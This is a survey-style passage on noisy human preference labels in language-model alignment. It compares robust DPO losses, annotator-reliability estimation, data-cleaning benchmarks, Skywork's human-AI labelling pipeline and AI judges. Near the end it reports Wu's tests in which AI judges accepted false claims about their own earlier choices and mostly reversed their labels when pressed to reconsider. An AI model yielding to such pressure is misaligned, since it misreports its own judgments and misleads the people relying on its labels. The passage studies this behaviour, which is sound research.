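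A single noise rate for all pairs is unrealistic, because people make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also considers a flip probability of 1 − σ(α · gap), where the gap is the true difference in reward. With α = 0.5, labels are wrong 27% of the time at a gap of 2 and 48% of the time at a gap of 0.2. With α = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model, so the ordinary loss already accounts for the flips.

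### Methods that look for the wrong labels

Most later methods try to work out which pairs to trust, and they differ in what they assume about the bad ones.

- Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), assumes that pairs differ in reliability and gives each pair a weight.
- ROPO, the method of Liang, Chen and colleagues, assumes that pairs the model is very uncertain about are more likely to be wrong. It reduces their influence and alternates training with filtering.
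- R3M assumes that wrong labels are rare outliers in otherwise sound data.
- RE-PO estimates the probability that each label is correct and trains on both directions in proportion.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds a third possibility, that neither answer in a pair is clearly better. The method compares the model's current preference on a pair with its recent average. Strong agreement with the label counts as evidence that the label is right, and strong disagreement as evidence that it is flipped. A weak preference suggests a tie. Based on this evidence, the method mixes the ordinary loss, the reversed loss and a tie loss that pulls the two scores together. This could help with pairs like those in the Wisconsin study where both answers were bad, although the tie loss equalises the scores without lowering them.

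The model may use its own mistaken judgments to "correct" human labels. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this risk and begin with ordinary DPO, introducing the corrections gradually. When they raised the share of flipped labels from 5% to 30%, the average weight given to the possibility that a label was flipped rose from 0.27 to 0.47. This weight responds to errors but, as they point out, does not estimate how many there are.

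With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO's answers had a win rate of 61.9% against a DPO model trained on unflipped data, compared with 56.9% for ROPO and 38.8% for RE-PO. The test had only 80 prompts, so the lead over ROPO is four prompts. The labels in the main training set, UltraFeedback, also came from an AI system rather than from people. On a dataset with several human labels per pair, the average tie weight was higher when most annotators called a tie than when they were unanimous, as it should be, but only slightly (0.100 against 0.081).

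Qu and colleagues train a small extra network to set the weights. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and adjust the weights so that the language model's preference between the answers is the same for the original and the translated prompt. This method needs no verified labels, but a model can be consistently wrong about both versions of a prompt.

They also compared several of the corrections. They flipped labels in Anthropic-HH, trained Llama-2-7B with each method, and had GPT-5.1 compare the answers with those of plain DPO on 800 prompts. The table shows each method's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses.

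| Method | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | −20.8 | −20.9 | −9.3 |
| Robust DPO | +25.3 | +32.5 | +22.1 |
| Dr. DPO | +40.1 | +44.0 | +23.6 |
| Learned weights | +44.9 | +60.8 | +24.0 |

Smoothing performed worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, probably because it further weakens preferences that the flips have already weakened. The learned weights lost nearly all their advantage over Dr. DPO at a flip rate of 40%. At that rate the network barely distinguished correct labels from flipped ones, giving them average weights of 0.519 and 0.498.

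Zhu and colleagues weight individual tokens instead of whole pairs, on the grounds that a wrong answer can still contain correct statements.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

The gains reported for robust DPO and learned weights come from experiments in which researchers flipped labels at random. Real annotators have habits, which several people may share, so their errors may not be random. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), a method built for natural disagreement. RGPO needs several labels per pair, and ideally a record of who gave each one.

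RGPO assumes that every pair has a hidden true label: A is better, B is better, or they are tied. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix, a three-by-three table whose entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that j answers k when the true label is t. An annotator who avoids taking sides, for example, has high values in the "tie" column. Both the true labels and the matrices are unknown, so the method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the matrices, an approach that Dawid and Skene published in 1979.

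1. Given the current matrices, calculate the probability of each possible truth for every pair. This probability is proportional to p_t · C_1(t, y_1) · C_2(t, y_2) · …, where p_t is how common truth t is overall and y_j is annotator j's label.
2. Given these probabilities, recalculate how often each annotator gives each answer for each truth, and how common each truth is.
3. Repeat until the numbers settle.

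Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two who are right 60% of the time pick B. If we ignore ties and assume A and B are equally common as true labels, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 when A is the true label and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 when B is. A therefore has an 80% chance of being the true label, even though B won the vote.

RGPO drops pairs whose most likely label is a tie and weights the rest by agreement. Each annotator's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries in their matrix, that is, their probability of being right averaged over the three possible truths. Ignoring votes for a tie, let P be the share of votes for A, with each vote counted in proportion to reliability. The consistency s and the weight of the pair in the DPO loss are

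s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ (tanh(s / λ) + 1), with λ = 1 by default

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large inputs. For five equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gives s = 1 and a weight of 0.88. A 3–2 vote gives s = 0.03 and a weight of 0.51. Since s is never negative, even an evenly split pair keeps a weight of 0.50 if the method picks a winner for it. Huang and colleagues describe the weights of such disputed pairs as minimal, but by this formula a unanimous pair counts for less than twice as much.

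RGPO was tested on two datasets, MultiPref (10,461 pairs and 227 annotators) and a version of HelpSteer2 (11,824 pairs). It was added to DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Scores on two standard benchmarks improved in 32 of 36 comparisons. With DPO, the gains were at most about 3 points. On MultiPref, adding RGPO to DPO raised Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered Qwen's from 78.2% to 77.1%.

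RGPO produced its largest gains when added to SimPO, partly because SimPO had performed so badly without it. Llama's Arena-Hard win rate was 36.9% before any preference training. After training on HelpSteer2, it was 6.1% with SimPO alone and 26.1% with RGPO added.

Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing and discarding pairs. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple average of the annotators' judgments. When Huang and colleagues removed the weighting but kept the estimated labels, Llama scored 45.4% on Arena-Hard, which preserved more than half of the gain. With the weighting but not the estimated labels, it scored 42.5%, lower than with plain DPO.

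HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone whose label was stored in the same position as one person. A reliability score for several people combined in this way is hard to interpret.

RGPO also treats minority tastes as errors, as robust DPO does, so annotators who hold them will seem unreliable, however careful and consistent they are. Huang and colleagues write that the hidden label isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer, but the matrices still count departures from it as errors.

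### Can one noise model cover every kind of bad label?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that the field already has the tools it needs. On this view, a Bradley-Terry model with extra parameters for each annotator and each item could absorb whatever pattern the inconsistencies follow. They agree that such models are available, but argue that different responses need different treatment:

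- exclude or downweight answers from people with no real opinion
- improve the question when people form a view on the spot, and interpret their answers with caution
- fix the task, or screen the annotators, when answers come from confusion or careless reading
- train on genuine preferences, using methods that can represent disagreement

They also point out that in their data inconsistent annotators were more lenient about harm, whereas standard noise models expect errors to be symmetric.

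Leniency by itself is a weak argument against richer models. A confusion matrix can represent an annotator who errs more in one direction than the other, and PLC-DPO's tie state accounts for pairs without a meaningful preference. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on that preference can be defensible.

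Their case is stronger when different causes produce the same labels, because no extra parameter can then distinguish those causes. Asking people the same question twice doesn't expose an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" when the developers meant "informative", because the answers stay the same. RGPO may treat this annotator as unreliable. To discover the misunderstanding, someone has to ask what the annotator thought the question meant.

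## Can the labels be cleaned, collected better or replaced by AI judgments?

Corrected losses leave the dataset as it is. Cleaning methods instead reverse or delete suspicious labels before training starts. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, built one such method, Source-Aware Cleaning, on their six sources of unreliability. It sorts the pairs in Anthropic-HH by the votes of the eight-model reward model committee and applies three rules:

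- flip the label if all eight models vote against it (about 7% of pairs)
- delete harmlessness pairs where only one to three models support the label, because "both are bad" pairs were most common there
- keep the rest, including pairs on which people disagree for reasons of taste

The rules are crude. The first flips some labels that flipping can't correct, because both answers are bad. When the lab examined pairs where its own members also opposed a unanimously rejected label, 18% of them had two answers that were harmful, false or irrelevant. The second rule deletes 31% of the harmlessness pairs, which make up about a quarter of the dataset, and nobody checks whether both answers in the deleted pairs are bad.

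The researchers used DPO to train one Llama-3-8B model on the cleaned data and another on the original data, and GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts. The model trained on cleaned data had a win-tie rate of 77%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Ties count toward both models' win-tie rates, so two equally good models can both score above 50%. If they tie on 30% of prompts, each has a win-tie rate of 65%.

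They also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%. They tested each model on pairs from its own dataset, so the test pairs behind the second figure had been cleaned by the same method. Cleaning a test makes it easier. If a model gets 72 of 100 pairs right, and cleaning flips the labels on seven pairs it got wrong and deletes eight pairs, four of which it got right, the same model now gets 75 of 92 right, or 82%.

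*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) found a much smaller gain on the full test splits of the same dataset. Its cleaning changed about 2.4% of the data, flipping 2,890 labels and deleting 974 pairs, and accuracy rose by 0.5 to 0.6 points. A variant that used fewer resources achieved most of that gain by deleting all 8,344 pairs that a statistical filter had flagged, including 4,969 that a second check had cleared as consistent.

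### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, NeurIPS 2025) uses a benchmark called PrefCleanBench to compare 13 methods that identify bad preference pairs in four different ways.

- **LLM judge:** GPT-4o scores both answers from 1 to 10. A label counts as wrong if the rejected answer scores higher.
- **Reward gap:** Eight models trained on the dataset itself score both answers. The 10% to 40% of pairs with the lowest average r(chosen) − r(rejected) count as wrong.
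- **Committee:** Six public reward models vote. A label counts as wrong if all six prefer the rejected answer, or, under the majority rule, if at least four do.
- **Heuristics:** Two methods keep only the 6,000 prompts that rank highest for complexity or diversity. Three others measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the answer, and treat pairs with a poor score as unreliable.

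Yeh and Li applied these methods to Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They trained Llama-3-8B on each version of the data, first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO. On 200 prompts, they measured how often GPT-4o judged a model's answer to be at least as good as that of the model trained on uncleaned data (the win-tie rate). A reward model not used in the cleaning also scored the answers, and the table shows its average scores for some of the methods.

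| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| LLM judge, delete | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| LLM judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap, delete | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Unanimous committee, delete | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Unanimous committee, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
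| Majority committee, delete | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority committee, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Most complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |

Of the 13 methods, only deleting pairs by majority vote raised the reward on all four datasets. The gain was large on Anthropic-HH and small on UltraFeedback, where ten methods lowered the reward. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so its results provide little evidence about human error.

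Five ways of detecting bad labels each had two versions, one that deleted the labels and one that flipped them. Deleting gave the higher reward in 16 of 20 comparisons across the four datasets. This revises the 2024 advice to flip bad labels, but one of the exceptions is the case for which that advice was given. On Anthropic-HH, flipping unanimously rejected labels gave a reward of 6.842, while deleting them gave 6.278. The 13 methods tested did not include Source-Aware Cleaning as a whole.

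Flipping a label helps only when the annotator picked the worse of two usable answers. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority rule had flagged and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings, vague questions and requests to describe products without any data about them. The answers were generic or invented, so flipping the label did not help. Some of the flagged labels had been right. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that chosen answers to better-written prompts receive higher rewards.

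Their explanation for the committee's advantage over a single judge is less convincing. They argue that when both answers are harmful, GPT-4o has about a 50% chance of agreeing with the label, while the committee is more likely to delete the pair because its votes are mixed. But if six models voted at random, four or more would disagree with the label only 34% of the time.

Majority deletion also worked with most other training methods, raising the reward in 30 of 32 combinations of eight methods and four datasets. The reward fell most with CPO, a relative of DPO, on HelpSteer2, from 6.920 to 4.305. The same model had a win-tie rate of 70.5% when judged by GPT-4o, so the two measures can conflict. With four other base models, majority deletion lowered the reward in 5 of 16 cases, all on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

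In the benchmark, robust DPO, whose loss corrects for an assumed rate of random label flips, scored below plain DPO on every dataset when both were trained on uncleaned data.

| Uncleaned data | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Robust DPO | 4.240 | 3.656 | 4.900 | 5.811 |

Robust DPO beat plain DPO in earlier tests where researchers flipped labels at random, so it may handle random errors better than natural ones. Poor tuning could also explain Yeh and Li's result, since they list one learning rate and one β for preference training and don't give the noise rate they assumed.

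### How far can these gains be trusted?

None of the four datasets has verified labels. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they therefore can't measure how many bad labels a method misses or how many good ones it removes. They also warn that cleaning may remove minority views. Majority deletion is more likely to do this than Source-Aware Cleaning, which deliberately kept most disputes over taste.

Different detectors can give very different results for the same dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports that Cleanlab flagged 1.44% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the chosen answers in a version of that dataset unsafe. Both figures can be right, because the label marks the safer of two answers. Both answers may still be unsafe, and a method that looks for wrong rankings won't detect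 that.

Reward models also clean the data and grade the result. If the committee and the grader both give higher scores to a certain style, deleting the pairs that contradict those scores will raise the grade whether or not people prefer that style. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. Three of the six committee members in PrefCleanBench are versions of Gemma-2-27B. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models, and majority deletion still did best in most cases. On UltraFeedback, however, one of these two models scored no cleaning higher than all 13 cleaning methods.

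The benchmark has no baseline that deletes pairs at random, so its results don't show whether the gains came from better labels or a smaller dataset. This matters because keeping only the 6,000 most complex prompts, under 4% of Anthropic-HH, raised the reward to 6.720 without any check of the labels. Cleaning also changed which answers the model imitated before DPO, and this may explain some of the gains.

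Some of the numbers also look unstable. On PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting the pairs that were unanimously rejected cut the reward from 6.318 to 3.273, but deleting those rejected by a majority raised it to 8.478, even though this removes all the same pairs and more.

### Wrong, close or too hard?

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, ICML 2025) argues that some pairs are harmful because they are too difficult for the model, even if their labels are correct. Its method, Selective DPO, finds these pairs in three steps.

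1. Split the data in half at random, train a model with DPO on each half, and do this three times, for six models in all.
2. Measure each pair's loss under the three models that did not train on it, and take the average.
3. Train the final model on the pairs with the lowest loss, from easy to hard. For UltraFeedback, they kept the easiest 50%.

On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where an AI judge compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, Selective DPO raised the win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers, which probably contributed to the gains. Correcting for length reduces the gain from 16.4 to 12.0 points for Mistral-7B and from 9.8 to 6.7 points for Llama-3-8B.

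To test whether the hard pairs were simply mislabelled, the researchers flipped the labels on the hardest 40%. Performance still dropped when training reached them. This rules out most of the labels being backwards, but many still could have been. If 30% of the hard labels were wrong, flipping them all would make 70% wrong. Better evidence that the problem was difficulty comes from comparing model sizes. The best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

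A high DPO loss means the model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one, so Selective DPO ranks pairs almost the same way as the reward-gap method in PrefCleanBench. In PrefCleanBench, deleting 40% of UltraFeedback lowered the reward from 4.109 to 3.731. The two studies differ in β, in how they measured success and in whether the scoring models had already trained on the pairs, and any of these differences could explain their conflicting results.

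Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, instead delete pairs where a reward model gives both answers similar scores. GPT-4 agreed with 83% of the human labels in the fifth of a sample with the largest score gaps, and less often where gaps were small. But the filter ignores which answer scored higher, so it keeps a pair even when the answer the human rejected scored much higher. It also removes the close calls that contributed most to what a reward model learned in Wu's experiments.

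### Combining people and AI

Skywork AI, a Chinese developer, combined human and AI labelling on a much larger scale. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. People carefully verified a small "gold" set, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set after seeing similar pairs that people had judged. The researchers then trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. The reward model's mistakes determined which kinds of pairs the language models labelled next. After eight rounds, the researchers checked the remaining millions of pairs automatically, partly with a reward model trained only on human-verified labels.

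The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the comparison. In the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over filtering without them.

A second test compared three ways for people to work:

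| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No human curation | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also a full protocol with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The annotators worked on three different sets of pairs, and differences in the sets' quality could account for up to 0.6 points, enough to explain the whole gain from unaided judgment. Most crowdworkers have labelled preference data in roughly this unaided way. The larger gains came from giving people a clear question and the means to check facts and run code.

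Flipping also worked for Skywork, where adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average from 85.8 to 88.6. Flipping seems to work when there is good evidence that a particular label is wrong, which fits the results for unanimous votes on Anthropic-HH.

### Better ways to collect labels

Yeh, Tao and colleagues recommend a "both are bad" button, so that developers can drop pairs marked this way. They argue that excluding bad pairs improved their models, but their experiment deleted a group in which such pairs were common and also flipped other labels, so it didn't test the button itself.

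Recent projects offer annotators more choices. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw a reference answer and could choose "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". These annotators were auditing finished models, not producing training data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* let annotators answer "about the same" and give written reasons. Its researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and odd behaviour. They tested models only on the "much better" pairs because repeat judgments were so inconsistent for slight preferences.

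*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. Ties were more common between closely matched models. Recording ties didn't reduce the number of judgments needed to tell two such models apart, which was in the thousands however the researchers counted ties.

Asking several annotators about each pair can reveal disagreement, but measuring it precisely takes many labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues calculate that a developer needs up to 97 labels for one pair to estimate the share of people who prefer answer A within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each answer. That can expose some errors and disputes, but a 2–1 split among three raters is very different evidence from a 60–40 split in a whole population.

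A cheaper option is to focus people's time on doubtful labels. Yeh, Tao and colleagues suggest asking annotators to recheck labels that all the reward models disagree with, and adding annotators when the models disagree with each other. They didn't test this, although Skywork's pipeline similarly targeted the kinds of pairs its reward model got wrong.

Written reasons helped the Wisconsin lab tell mistakes from differences in standards, but they are weak evidence that someone holds a preference. When Wu secretly swapped people's choices, the justifications participants wrote for answers they had not chosen were as long as those for their real choices and took as much time to write.

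### Can an AI judge replace the annotator?

LLM judges are cheap. Yeh and Li estimate that GPT-4o could judge all of Anthropic-HH for about $350. Yeh, Tao and colleagues worry about bias and truthfulness if no person oversees the judge. PrefCleanBench tested flipping every label that GPT-4o disagreed with, which lowered the average reward on all four datasets. This comes close to a direct test of replacement, because it adopts GPT-4o's preference wherever it has one. GPT-4o and the judges behind Skywork's 0.1-point gain are now old, and newer models may do better.

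AI labels can also contain more widespread errors than an individual annotator usually makes. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only by manual inspection, months after the release. Correcting it changed which answer counted as better in nearly half of the examples.

Wu tested whether AI judges stick to their choices better than people do. Fifteen language models each compared 200 pairs from Anthropic-HH and gave reasons. Wu then calmly told them that they had preferred the other answer and asked them to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. Most did far better than the human participants, but they had the advantage that their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When the first reply contained only the choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from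 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still almost never accepted the false statement.

In another condition, Wu reported the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The 13 models with usable results gave way at a median rate of 91.4%; a coding error had spoiled this condition for the other two. This suggests that asking a judge to reconsider is a poor way to check a label, because the request can change the answer. It doesn't mean that 91% of a judge's labels are wrong, since a judge that labels data automatically normally faces no such pressure.

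### Where people still decide

Developers have replaced human labels most completely where a program can check the answer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe rewards based on comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running tests on code. They still train reward models because, they say, simple rules often can't capture complex preferences.

Preference datasets differ in how much of the labelling is done by people and how much by AI. GPT-4 produced all of UltraFeedback's labels, people and AI together labelled PKU-SafeRLHF, and HelpSteer2 relies on people. Rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain, can also depend on human choices. Lv and colleagues, for example, learned theirs from experts' comparisons of research reports.

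At Skywork, language models and reward models handled nearly all of the 26 million pairs. People wrote the protocol, settled the gold labels and edited the criteria that guided the AI judges. Annotators could consult AI systems but were not allowed to leave the decision entirely to them. The rest of the pipeline depends on these human judgments, so a mistake in the gold set can spread to millions of labels. This is one developer's account from 2025, and the largest laboratories may divide the work differently.
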